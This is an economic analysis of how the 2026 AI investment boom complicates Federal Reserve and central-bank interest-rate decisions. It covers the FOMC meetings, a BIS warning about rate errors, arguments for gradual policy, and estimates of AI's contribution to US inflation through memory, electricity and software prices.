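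The finances of the AI boom look sounder than those of the 1990s boom, though how much sounder is uncertain. Barr notes that most of the big investors are "hugely profitable", but also cites an estimate that AI will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. Some companies now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more instead of the usual three. For $30 billion of chips, using five years reduces the annual cost in the accounts from $10 billion to $6 billion, which raises reported annual profits by $4 billion. In the early 2000s, overbuilding of fibre-optic networks contributed to the largest wave of bond defaults since the 1930s. If today's companies are stronger, they can also bear higher interest rates more easily, so their strength is little reason to cut rates.

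The difference in government borrowing is more awkward for Warsh. Wiseman notes that the United States ran budget surpluses in the late 1990s, whereas the Congressional Budget Office now expects federal debt to reach 120% of GDP by 2035. By Warsh's own account of what causes inflation, deficits this large should make inflation harder to control, whatever effect AI has.

The starting level of interest rates also differs. Musalem points out that the real policy rate was above 3% in the mid-1990s. In June 2026 the middle of the Fed's target range was about 3.6%, only 0.3 points above core inflation. With a natural rate of 1% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gave a rate of 4.95%. Even the existing rate would have matched the rule only if the economy had about 2.7% of hidden slack. Warsh's extra point of productivity growth would take more than two and a half years to create that much slack,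 even if it led to no extra spending.

### Which 1990s?

Warsh drew his lesson from 1996, while Goolsbee drew his from 1999. Wiseman reports that Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard complained that Warsh and Bessent "talk only about the dovish 1995/96 version of Greenspan". Musalem also cited the inflation of the 1970s as a warning.

Even the 1996 precedent was a case for holding rates steady. Goolsbee pointed out that Greenspan's colleagues had debated whether to raise rates, and that nobody had asked whether faster productivity was a reason to cut them. Yung reports in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* that several officials in February also saw a productivity boom as a reason for patience.

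This objection was strongest while Warsh was arguing for cuts. By June 2026 the FOMC was deciding whether to hold or raise rates, as Greenspan had, so the comparison with him fitted the decision better than it had in November. But it fitted the economic data less well, because inflation was now rising. Goolsbee's comparison with 1999 fits the high share prices and expectations of 2026, but it isn't a clear guide either, because it is still uncertain whether the Fed raised rates too far in 2000.

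### The June meeting

Warsh chaired the FOMC for the first time on 16 and 17 June. American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting* reports that consumer prices had risen 4.2% over the year to May, the most since 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the committee voted 12–0 to keep its policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, but dropped wording from its statement that had hinted at cuts. A few participants saw a case for raising the rate immediately.

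The discussion of AI followed the order that Warsh's critics had described, with higher prices first and lower costs later. Many participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology and electricity. Most thought growth above potential, partly because of AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. Some said AI would eventually lower costs and expand supply, but that this would probably take time. The minutes record no proposal to cut rates on the grounds of AI's productivity gains. Participants who could imagine lower rates tied them to a general easing of inflation, which they expected mainly as tariff and energy effects faded.

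Most participants described two scenarios. If inflation soon began returning to 2%, almost all of them would hold the policy rate or eventually lower it. If AI demand, the war or tariffs kept inflation high while the labour market was stable, almost all would raise it. They were divided over which scenario was more likely. Many thought the rate should end the year within or slightly below its current range, and many others thought it should be higher. A survey of market participants pointed to no change until a cut in the second quarter of 2027, while market prices implied a rise by the middle of that year.

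Warsh declined to publish his own projection, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path*. He instead set up five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs. The task forces were consistent with his April request for better data, but without his projection, nobody outside the Fed could tell how much his view of AI still influenced his view of rates.

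### Central bankers in Sintra

Two weeks later Warsh met his foreign counterparts at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, from 29 June to 1 July. The ECB's programme (2026) listed him on the closing policy panel with the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada. ECO News' *ECB Sintra forum puts AI and growth at centre stage* reports that AI also came up in most other sessions, including a discussion between OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the ECB's Philip Lane.

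The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports that Warsh said inflation was still too high, although Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually lower it. Most policymakers at the gathering agreed that, with demand already strong, it would be risky to cut rates for productivity gains that had not yet arrived. Warsh remained as enthusiastic as ever about AI. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that he compared its progress to the "first to second inning" of a baseball game. But if AI is at such an early stage, most of its benefits to supply are still to come, while companies are already paying for the data centres.

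According to The Corner's *ECB and Fed adopt 'dovish' stance in Sintra* (2026), the ECB had raised its policy rate in June mainly out of concern about energy prices, but Lagarde now considered the risks more balanced because the United States and Iran had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. She acknowledged that Europe was behind in AI investment. The euro area therefore faced less direct pressure from AI construction, but it could also expect the productivity gains to come later.

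Torsten Slok of Apollo told the forum that AI would affect financial stability whether it did better or worse than people expected, according to Reuters. Macklem said the internet had turned out better than anyone had imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble".

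## 28 July 2026: The BIS economists' warning about rate errors

Four weeks after the Sintra forum, Aldasoro and three other BIS economists argued that a central bank could misjudge AI in either direction. Most of their six-page paper covers AI's effects on investment, trade, share prices and jobs. The warning takes up three sentences near the end and depends on the argument before it.

### How the argument works

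A central bank can often tell what is driving the economy by comparing output with inflation. If people spend more, both tend to rise. If firms can produce more, output rises and inflation tends to fall. AI spoils this test because it raises spending and productive capacity at once. Suppose the AI buildout adds half a percentage point to inflation while cheaper production takes half a point off. The two effects cancel out, so inflation stays where it was, and the central bank may wrongly conclude that AI has little effect on prices. Inflation will then move as soon as one of the effects fades.

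AI's effects also vary by industry. Chip makers have prospered, but in February 2026 AI hurt share prices and job prospects at companies that sell software by subscription. Averages can hide such differences. If an industry that produces 5% of output grows by 20% and everything else grows by 1%, total growth is about 2%. That may look normal even though most of the economy is weak. The central bank has only one policy rate for the whole economy.

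The AI boom also affects countries differently, so a central bank cannot simply copy another's conclusions. AI-related electronics accounted for more than 70% of Asia's export growth in 2026, up from 46% the year before, according to 金融界's *“央行的央行”警告：AI正成为利率决策的干扰项* (2026). The same article reports that Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, thinks AI's effect on inflation depends on whether energy supply can keep up with the demand for computing. The boom could therefore be less inflationary in a country with spare power stations.

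AI may raise inflation first and lower it later, so a central bank that correctly treats AI as a source of demand in 2026 could be wrong to do so in 2028.

For these reasons, the BIS economists say, AI may alter the natural rates of interest and unemployment, and a central bank may mistake a temporary boom for a lasting rise in potential output. If the bank overestimates supply or underestimates demand, it leaves its policy rate too low, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it sets the rate too high.

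More uncertainty about the economy usually means larger rate errors, but mistakes about different benchmarks can cancel out. Under the Taylor rule, a 1% rise in potential output that spending does not match offsets a half-point rise in the natural rate of interest, so a central bank that misses both changes still sets the correct rate. A bank that notices only the higher potential output does worse, setting its rate half a point too low.

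### What the bank believes and what is true

Suppose output turns out 2% higher than a central bank had forecast, while inflation is as expected. The Taylor rule adds one percentage point to the policy rate if extra spending is the cause, and nothing if potential output has risen by the same 2%. For simplicity, the table attributes all the extra output to one cause or the other.

| | In truth, mostly demand | In truth, mostly supply |
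|---|---|---|
| **The bank believes it is mostly demand** and raises its rate by one point | The rate is about right and keeps inflation from rising | The rate is one point too high, and some people lose their jobs unnecessarily |
| **The bank believes it is mostly supply** and leaves its rate alone | The rate is one point too low, and inflation rises | The rate is about right, and the economy can use its new capacity |

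A central bank can set the wrong rate even if it correctly sees that supply has grown. If the extra supply comes from a lasting productivity gain that also raises the natural rate of interest by half a point, the policy rate should rise by half a point. A bank that keeps its old estimate of the natural rate will then set its policy rate half a point too low. That error is as large as the one made by a bank that wrongly sees only demand and sets its rate half a point too high.

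A central bank that thinks both explanations are equally likely can raise its rate by half a point, and it will be wrong by half a point either way. If large errors do disproportionate harm, as economists usually assume, this is better than risking a full-point error for the chance of being exactly right.

### What the bulletin leaves out

Aldasoro and colleagues do not estimate how large a rate error AI might cause or how likely one is, which makes their warning harder to use. They also do not say which error is more likely. They recommend no policy rate for any country, understandably, since the BIS serves central banks with very different economies.

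Suppose a central bank's estimate of the output gap is typically off by 1.5 points for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and AI adds a separate error that is typically one point. Separate errors sometimes offset each other, so they don't simply add up:

combined error = √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8 points

Under the Taylor rule, the typical rate error grows from 0.75 to 0.9 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the policy rate is more than a point off rises from about 18% to 27%. If AI's own contribution were three points instead of one, that chance would be about 55%. AI raises the risk in both cases, as the BIS economists claim, but a central bank could reasonably treat the smaller increase as a minor problem and the larger one as its main problem.

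A rate error depends on the difference between what a central bank believes and what is true. Aldasoro and colleagues mention the risk of setting rates too low before the risk of setting them too high, and they describe AI's effects on demand as large and already visible but its effects on supply as still uncertain. This does not necessarily mean they are more worried about rates that are too low. A central bank that has read the same evidence and already raised its rate to allow for strong demand may have raised it too far.

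Without numbers, the warning will also be hard to check against events. Central banks made rate errors long before AI, so another one in 2027 would prove little. A string of good decisions wouldn't disprove the warning either, since a risk can rise without leading to harm.

### Brainard's case for small steps

The BIS economists write that "a gradual and data-dependent approach may help reduce the risk of policy errors". They don't define "gradual" or "data-dependent", but central bankers usually mean changing rates in small steps and deciding each step from the latest figures instead of committing to a path in advance.

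The classic argument for small steps comes from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), which considers a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will work. Suppose inflation will be one percentage point above target next year unless the central bank acts. Raising the policy rate by one point lowers inflation by one point on average, but the effect is equally likely to be half a point or one and a half points.

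| Rate rise | Inflation's distance from target if the effect is weak | If the effect is strong | Average miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 points | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 point | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 points | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.40 |

Raising the rate by a full point puts inflation on target on average, but a rise of 0.8 points gives the lowest average squared miss, a measure that counts one large miss as worse than two half its size. Because the bank is unsure how strongly its rate affects inflation, a larger move makes the result less certain. The bank therefore does better to raise the rate by less than the full point and accept inflation slightly above target on average.

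Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999), in *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, give the general formula in a simple model of inflation targeting. It implies that the best response is a fraction of what the bank would do if it were certain:

fraction = average effect² ÷ (average effect² + variance of the effect)

In the example, the average effect is 1 and the variance is 0.5² = 0.25, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. If the uncertainty doubled from 0.5 to 1, the fraction would fall to 50%. A cautious bank therefore spreads its response over time, because it has to deal with the remaining inflation in the next period.

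Central bankers like this argument. John Williams, who had earlier worked with Orphanides on rules for an uncertain economy, argued for caution in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (2013). In March 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, put it more simply: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Philip Jefferson restated Brainard's argument in a Federal Reserve speech in April 2024.

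But Brainard's result is about uncertainty over what a rate change will do, and the BIS economists are mainly worried about uncertainty over the state of the economy. Suppose the bank knows that a one-point rise lowers inflation by exactly one point, but doesn't know whether inflation would otherwise be half a point or one and a half points above target. A full one-point rise gives an average squared miss of 0.25, and a more cautious rise of 0.8 points gives a worse one, 0.29. In this case the bank should act on its best estimate as if it were certain, a principle economists call certainty equivalence.

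In September the head of the BIS, Hernández de Cos, said that AI also adds to uncertainty about how monetary policy affects the economy, according to 东方财富网's *AI投资狂飙之际 BIS发出警告：金融稳定风险正在累积* (2026). This is plausible, because nobody knows how much a rate rise would slow investment by companies with large profits and long fixed-rate bonds. If so, Brainard's argument would apply, but the July bulletin does not make this case.

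Poor data provides a better argument for the BIS economists' advice. If a central bank cannot tell whether a rise in output comes from demand, supply or a measurement error, it should give some weight to each possibility. Batini and colleagues cite work by the economist Kosuke Aoki in which this leads to a smaller response, because the bank does not rely on a single explanation. They also cite two studies of the United States in which the best response to the economy is much smaller if the output gap or inflation is badly measured. The half-point rise in the earlier example follows the same logic. A bank certain of strong demand would raise rates by twice as much, but half a point is the full response to this bank's own estimate.

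### When caution costs more

Dennis explains in *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* (2005) that Brainard's result does not hold for every kind of uncertainty, and Brainard noted exceptions too. The most relevant exception for an AI boom is uncertainty about how long inflation lasts once it has risen, which the economist Ulf Söderström studied in 2002.

Suppose a central bank does not know whether half or all of this year's excess inflation will carry over into next year. If it leaves inflation one point above target, next year's excess could be between half a point and a full point. If it raises rates enough to leave only 0.2 points, next year's excess would be between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Unlike in Brainard's example, a larger rate rise makes the outcome more certain here, because less excess inflation remains that could persist.

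When Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, argued for strong action against inflation in August 2022, she admitted that most central banks had underestimated how persistent it was, according to Reuters' *ECB needs to act forcefully against inflation to maintain trust, Schnabel says* (2022). She considered both the likelihood and the cost of high inflation becoming part of people's expectations "uncomfortably high".

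Caution can itself affect those expectations. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, point out that Brainard's model has no households or firms trying to guess what the policymaker will do. The three Banque de France economists add them and find what they call a "cautiousness bias". Their result is easy to see with the numbers from the Brainard example:

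1. Inflation is heading for one point above target, and people know that the bank offsets only 80% of any excess.
2. They therefore expect some inflation to remain, and set higher prices and wages. This adds to the inflation that the bank has to fight.
3. Expectations settle at 0.25 points above target, so the bank faces an excess of 1.25 points.
4. The bank offsets 80% of 1.25, which means raising its rate by a full point. Inflation ends up 0.25 points above target.

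The cautious bank raises its rate as much as a bold one would, but misses its target. In this simple version, people foresee both the inflation and the bank's caution. When Dupraz and colleagues assume that people learn more slowly, a small response is enough at first, but the bank has to catch up later. The danger is therefore greatest when people have already learned to expect caution.

Acting slowly can also do harm when the policy rate is too high. Dupraz and colleagues cite research in which people lose skills during long unemployment, so a central bank that delays rate cuts can push the economy into a slump from which it recovers slowly or not at all. If AI is making old skills obsolete at the same time, a delay could be more damaging than usual.

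### Waiting for data

A more practical problem with data-dependent policy is that the data arrive late and change. Dennis writes that US statisticians publish three estimates of GDP for every quarter, filling gaps in the early ones with educated guesses, and that even the third includes some guesses. Each year they also revise figures going back several years. A central bank that wants reliable evidence of a productivity gain may have to wait for those revisions, as the FOMC found in the 1990s.

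The delays add up. Suppose the correct policy rate rises by one point. The central bank waits six months for the data to confirm the change, then raises its rate by a quarter of a point at each of four meetings, about six weeks apart. The last increase comes just over ten months after the change. With the usual lag, its full effect on inflation arrives roughly 28 to 34 months after the change. By then, AI's effect on the economy may be quite different.

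Small steps need not take effect this slowly. If lenders foresee all four increases, mortgage rates rise almost immediately. But a central bank that decides each step from the latest figures makes its next move harder to foresee. The BIS economists' advice to be data-dependent therefore works against their advice to move gradually, since gradual moves are most powerful when people can predict them.

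A central bank can also move gradually without doing too little overall. Dennis cites a study that searched for a rule that works well in five different models of the US economy. The rule it found changes the policy rate slowly but responds strongly to the output gap. That strong response makes the rule risky when estimates of potential output are poor.

The BIS economists' advice seems best suited to a central bank whose inflation is near target and whose public expects it to stay there. Such a bank can wait and correct a small error later. The advice is weaker for the United States in July 2026, where inflation had been above target for years. Small, tentative cuts would still have made sense there if inflation fell, but a slow response to rising inflation would have risked the problem that Schnabel described.

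### Is uncertainty about AI different?

Dennis distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. Data can be wrong, and so can a model or the numbers that economists put into it, such as how much investment falls when interest rates rise. In the hardest case, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, policymakers cannot list the possible models and so cannot give each one a probability.

Much of the uncertainty about AI is of a familiar kind. The Federal Reserve misjudged potential output and the natural rate of unemployment in the 1970s, decades before the AI boom. The range of possible outcomes is also fairly narrow over the two years that matter most for today's policy rate. The bulletin's median estimate is a productivity gain of half a percentage point a year, which would add 1% to potential output in that time. Under the Taylor rule, that would change the policy rate by half a percentage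 point if spending didn't respond.

The longer-term possibilities are much harder to judge, because economists have no historical record from which to estimate the odds that machines will come to do half of all cognitive work. These possibilities already matter for interest rates because they affect share prices, which in turn affect household spending. AI therefore brings Knightian uncertainty into today's demand, even if its effect on today's supply is small.

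The bank can deal with such uncertainty by choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example where output is 2% above forecast, it would raise its rate by half a point if setting the rate too low is as harmful as setting it too high by the same amount. If setting it too low is four times as harmful, the bank would raise it by about two-thirds of a point. This method needs no probabilities, but the bank still has to decide how harmful each error is. Aldasoro and colleagues do not compare the harm from the two errors.

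Economists who use this method usually find that central banks should act more forcefully. Batini and colleagues explain one such result, by Thomas Sargent, in which the main danger is that inflation lasts longer than expected. But Dupraz and colleagues cite work by Gadi Barlevy in which preparing for the worst leads to caution. A central bank should raise its rate quickly if it most fears lasting inflation, but it may prefer to wait if it most fears a collapse in AI shares. Uncertainty about AI is unusual mainly because both fears are reasonable at the same time.

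### How the press reported the warning

The bulletin attracted wide coverage for a technical paper. Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, described both misreadings. A central bank might mistake new productive capacity for overheating and set its rate too high, or productivity gains could hide strong demand. Jones wrote that the BIS had made no policy recommendations. That is true of interest rates, but the BIS did advise moving gradually.

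The *Financial Times* also covered the warning. Lenta.ru's *Экономисты предупредили о возможных ошибках в изменении ключевых ставок из-за бума ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report that links to the newspaper's article as its source, says the risk runs in both directions because AI could raise inflation in the short term or lower it through higher productivity. It also reports Warsh's view that a productivity revival would allow lower rates, and other Fed officials' warnings that data centres were raising prices.

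Axios named both errors too, but described the result of high rates as an accidental recession. The bulletin mentions only "unnecessarily restrictive conditions", which could be much milder. Axios also connected the warning to Warsh's task forces, whose recommendations were due by the end of the year. Besides productivity and jobs, some of them were studying how to measure inflation and collect economic data, which could help the Fed tell demand from supply.

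The trade publication Central Banking used the headline *Monetary policy missteps more likely amid AI boom*, which does not emphasise either error. Like Axios, it named all four authors. Jones attributed the argument to "the BIS", although the bulletin gives only its authors' views. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, included the warning in its database of AI incidents. The AI-generated entry, *BIS Warns AI Boom May Obscure Central Banks' Economic Signals*, classifies it as an "AI hazard" because bad interest-rate decisions could plausibly harm the economy.

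The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that central banks might overestimate AI's productivity gains, set rates too low and cause inflation that would be hard to contain. It called such miscalibration the greatest hidden danger to monetary policy worldwide, though Aldasoro and colleagues do not rank the danger against others. The article did not mention that rates could also be too high. Someone who read only this article might conclude that a higher policy rate is always safer, but it would be a mistake if AI has already raised what an economy can produce.

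## 2026: How AI demand reached consumer prices

AI was already raising US consumer prices when the BIS economists published their warning. Estimates of its contribution to core PCE inflation during 2026 range from about 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points, and as much as half of that may come from how statisticians measure software. FOMC members disagreed about whether the price pressure would stay with a few products or spread to everything else, a question that matters more for the policy rate than the size of the direct effect.

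### From memory factories to laptops and phones

Manufacturers make memory chips on silicon discs called wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number each month. According to Levin, the high-bandwidth memory in AI servers takes up a massive share of them. If AI's share of a factory's wafers rose from 20% to 40%, the number left for ordinary memory would fall by a quarter, from 80 in every 100 to 60, even though the factory processed as many wafers as before.

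Data centres also buy flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, that world prices for flash chips more than doubled in a year. They also searched online shops and found that the 20 best-selling flash drives cost about 70% more than in November 2025. The prices of blank CDs and DVDs, which contain no chips, had hardly changed. A tariff or higher shipping costs would probably have raised disc prices too, so the comparison is good, though simple, evidence that chip prices caused the increase.

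A rise in the price of one component can make the finished product much more expensive to produce. If a $1,000 laptop contains $100 of memory and the price of memory doubles, the laptop costs $100 more to make, which is 10% of its original price. In June, Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by 17% to 25%, citing an "extraordinary surge in demand for memory and storage", according to Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026). Microsoft announced that it would raise the prices of its Xbox consoles starting in August.

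Official figures show the increases moving along the supply chain. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026), a Richmond Fed article, reports that US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26.0% over the year to April, the most since records began in 1984. The latest consumer figures available in late October showed that prices for computers and related equipment had risen 9.7% in a year. Rugaber reported that the October consumer price release, published in the second week of November, showed smartphone prices rising at the fastest pace on record. Overall inflation also accelerated in October.

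### Electricity, copper and electricians

Data centres need power as well as chips. O'Trakoun found that producer prices for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits, were rising at double-digit annual rates. Engineering services for power and other utility projects cost 7.3% more in May than a year earlier, the largest annual rise since the data began in 2009. Utilities usually recover such costs from customers over many years, so the effect on household bills could outlast the memory shortage.

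Core inflation excludes energy, including household electricity. If electricity makes up 2% of household spending and its price rises by 5%, total inflation rises by 0.1 percentage points, but core inflation rises only if shops, laundries and other firms pass on their own higher power bills. Goldman Sachs's estimate that electricity adds 0.05 to 0.1 points to core inflation presumably reflects this indirect effect.

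Builders of homes and factories also need copper, land and skilled workers. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said that business owners in his district were frustrated because they competed with technology companies for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land" (Almazora, 2026, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*). Higher costs for these inputs can raise prices well beyond electronics, but those increases are much harder to trace to AI than an increase in the price of a flash drive.

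### Multiplying prices by index weights

A category's effect on inflation depends on how much of the index it makes up:

contribution = share of the index × price change

A category with 0.5% of the index that rises by 10% adds 0.05 points to inflation. Computer software and accessories have a much larger effect on one US index than on the other:

| | Share of the index | Price change over a year | Contribution |
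|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 points |
| Software and accessories in core PCE, to May | 1.2% | 14.5% | 0.17 points |
| Software and accessories in core CPI, to June | 0.035% | 17% | 0.006 points |

Until September 2026 both indexes used the same price series for this category, so nearly all of the difference comes from the share of spending each assigns to it. For the CPI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households what they buy. In 2024 they reported spending an average of about $35 on software, apps and portable memory. For the PCE index, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) starts from what businesses say they sell to consumers, which came to $94.7 billion in 2017, or around $750 per American household. Households may forget purchases, and businesses may count software that people buy for work, so the true share is probably in between.

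Core PCE inflation was 3.4% in May, 1.4 points above the Federal Reserve's 2% goal for total inflation. Software prices directly explain about an eighth of the excess. Their effect is larger when compared with their usual trend. They had been falling by about 5.3% a year, so a 14.5% rise is a swing of nearly 20 points, which adds about 0.24 points to core inflation.

Goldman expects more expensive components for computers and other electronics to add about 0.15 percentage points to core inflation over a year. If these products all rose in price by 9.7%, they would have to make up about 1.5% of the index to have that effect. If their prices would otherwise have fallen by 5%, a share of 1% would be enough.

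Outside economists have added up several categories:

| | What they measure | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| CIBC's *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation* | Total PCE inflation, May | About 0.3 points |
| Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation* | Core inflation over a year | 0.3 points, or 0.1 to 0.2 without measurement error |
| Goldman Sachs, in Almazora | Core PCE inflation, October | 0.45 points, about half of it from measurement |

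CIBC, a Canadian bank, compares how much computers, software and electricity contribute to inflation with their historical averages, and attributes the whole difference to AI. CIBC calls this method rough. It overstates AI's effect if tariffs or fuel costs also raised these prices, and understates it if AI raised prices in other categories.

Core PCE inflation usually runs 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points below core CPI inflation. In early 2026 it was 0.6 points above, and PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* attributes the recent widening largely to AI. Software can account for only a small part of this reversal of nearly a full point. Slower growth in housing costs probably explains more, because rents have a larger weight in the CPI. Still, the choice of index affects the policy rate. In September core CPI inflation was 2.6%, while Fed staff put core PCE inflation at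 about 3.1%. Under the Taylor rule, that half-point difference changes the prescribed rate by 0.75 points.

### How much better did the software get?

As with AI servers, part of a price increase may reflect better quality. If a laptop costs 10% more but is 5% better, its quality-adjusted price has risen by only about 4.8% (1.10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.048).

The BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for software and simply follows the price of the same product from month to month. This used to work because shops discounted an old version when a better one came out, and the discount roughly measured the improvement. A subscription that updates itself every few weeks has no old version to discount. If its price rises by 20% when the company adds an AI assistant, the index records the full 20% as inflation, however useful the assistant is.

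From November 2025 to March 2026, the price index for software and accessories rose at an annual rate of 73%. To estimate how much of this rise might reflect better software, Barbarino and colleagues compared newer and older AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 test results. The newer models scored 39% higher on average. Few households use spreadsheets for advanced mathematics, so the researchers treated 39% as an upper limit and assumed that consumer software had improved by a quarter or a half as much. They also removed flash drives and blank discs, which are in the CPI category but not the PCE one.

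| Assumption | Annual rate of price change, November to March | Contribution to core PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Published index | 73.1% | 0.66 points |
| Without drives and discs | 52.0% | 0.50 points |
| Also a quarter of AI's improvement | 22.0% | 0.24 points |
| Also half of AI's improvement | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| Prices kept falling at their old rate | −5.3% | −0.07 points |

The correction for drives and discs looks too large because Barbarino and colleagues subtract these products' contribution without giving their share of the index to software, which they calculate rose at a rate of 74%. If software filled the whole category, the 73% would hardly change. The quality adjustment matters much more, since the assumption of a quarter would by itself halve software's contribution, from 0.66 to about 0.33 points. But test scores are a poor guide to what households gain. A model that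 answers 70% of questions correctly instead of 50% has improved by 40%, and nobody knows how much that adds to the value of a household's word processor.

On 30 September the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) replaced the price index for this category. The new index combines the old CPI series with producer prices for game software and online hosting, according to the BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). This corrects the mix of products but does not directly measure how much better they have become. The BEA also changed how it measures the prices of legal services and portfolio management. TD Securities estimated that the three changes together would lower core PCE inflation in May by about 0.15 points, according to FXStreet's *United States* (2026).

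The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) give a similar figure. Staff put core inflation in August at 3.4% under the old method and 3.2% under the new one. That revision lowers the Taylor rule's rate by 0.3 points, although nothing in the economy has changed. It could also mislead anyone following the headlines, because two-thirds of the apparent fall in core inflation, from 3.4% in August to about 3.1% in September, came from the new method.

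### Separating AI from tariffs and oil

At the July, September and October meetings, Fed staff attributed high inflation to past tariff increases, energy costs and the AI buildout. They did not publish a figure for each. In July they said tariffs and AI together accounted for most of the rise in core goods inflation.

Energy is the easiest to separate, because total inflation includes it and core inflation doesn't. In May total PCE inflation was 4.1%, 0.7 points above the core rate because of energy and food prices. By September the total had fallen to 3.6%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The AI Inflation Paradox* (2026), and the difference to about half a point. These differences understate the effect of the conflict in the Middle East, since more expensive fuel also raises the cost of deliveries, flights and materials, which are part of core inflation. Electricity bills reflect both fuel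 costs and demand from data centres.

The effects of tariffs and AI are harder to tell apart because both raise the prices of goods. Core goods prices rose at an annual rate of 5.5% from November to March, after decades with almost no increase on average. Software accounted for 2.8 percentage points of that, which leaves 2.7 points for tariffs, more expensive electronics and everything else. The four-month figure overstates the importance of software, which added only half a point to core goods inflation over the full year to March.

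The timing is another clue, because a tariff increase drops out of annual inflation after a year. By July, several FOMC participants thought companies had largely finished passing on earlier tariffs. The September minutes described AI's effect on goods prices as growing and that of tariffs as fading, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in IT之家's *美联储官员：AI投资激增加剧了美国通胀压力* (2026).

If Goldman's October estimate is right, AI accounted for about 0.45 of the 1.1 percentage points by which core inflation exceeded 2% in September, and tariffs, indirect energy costs and other causes accounted for the remaining 0.65. Without the part Goldman attributes to measurement, AI's share falls from about 40% to about a quarter. Goldman's estimates for other rich countries average only 0.1 points, and its economist Megan Peters called AI-driven inflation mostly "a U.S. story", according to the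 Star-Telegram. Memory chips sell on a world market, so their price alone can hardly explain why AI raises inflation so much more in the U.S. The heavy weight of software in the PCE index probably explains much of the difference.

### A few dearer products or general inflation?

Economists call a rise in the price of one product due to scarcity a change in relative prices. People who pay more for phones have less left for restaurants and clothes, so unless their total spending grows, restaurants and clothing shops have less room to raise prices. A central bank may "look through" such a change and leave the policy rate alone. Raising the rate cannot increase the supply of memory, and the price of memory may have stopped rising by the time the higher rate takes full effect.

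General inflation occurs when total spending exceeds what the economy can produce, which lets sellers of nearly everything charge more. Waiting to respond makes the problem worse. Goolsbee told Semafor that overheated demand takes a long time to start and that "once it's going, it's hard to get rid of".

AI could change relative prices, as when data centres order memory, and could also raise prices generally, as spending by the centres' builders, suppliers and shareholders increases overall demand. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several participants thought the buildout had so far affected only "select categories" of consumer prices. Several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly by increasing total demand, or would do so fairly soon. A few said it was too early to tell.

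The Taylor rule gives a rough idea of how large an interest-rate error could be. Suppose AI adds 0.3 points to inflation. If this is a temporary change in relative prices, a central bank that looks through it sets its policy rate 0.45 points lower than the published inflation figure implies. If AI has also pushed spending 1% above potential output, the bank should count the 0.3 points in full and add half a point for the output gap. The two policy rates differ by almost a full percentage point, more than three times AI's measured contribution to inflation.

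Even members of the first group could not look through the increases indefinitely. San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly pointed out that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up (Brown and Irwin 2026, *SF Fed president*). The shock would then last longer than those the Fed normally ignores. After more than five years of inflation above the Fed's 2% goal, tolerating another long overshoot could also persuade people that the Fed no longer takes the goal seriously.

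Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, thought higher rates would hurt the wrong people. He argued that the Fed has little influence over AI demand, so offsetting it would require "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond to rates, such as housing and small businesses. This is a good argument against using interest rates to fight a chip shortage, but a weaker one if total demand is too high, because reducing other spending then frees electricians and materials.

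### What had changed by October

More participants discussed AI's direct effect on prices at the FOMC meeting of 27 and 28 October than in July. In July, "some" had mentioned price pressure on smartphones, computers, software and electricity. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* that "many" observed in October that the buildout was still straining supply and raising the prices of technology products. "Several" said the pressure was spreading beyond industries directly affected by data-centre construction, but "several" had also seen wider effects in July, so the wording does not show that this group had grown.

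In July many Fed policymakers thought inflation might persist. By October a "vast majority" worried that it could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI faded, according to ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026). This worry is about how firms and workers set prices and pay, whatever started the increases. Fed governor Christopher Waller said in November that businesses seemed more willing to pass on their costs and believed customers could handle price increases of about 3%.

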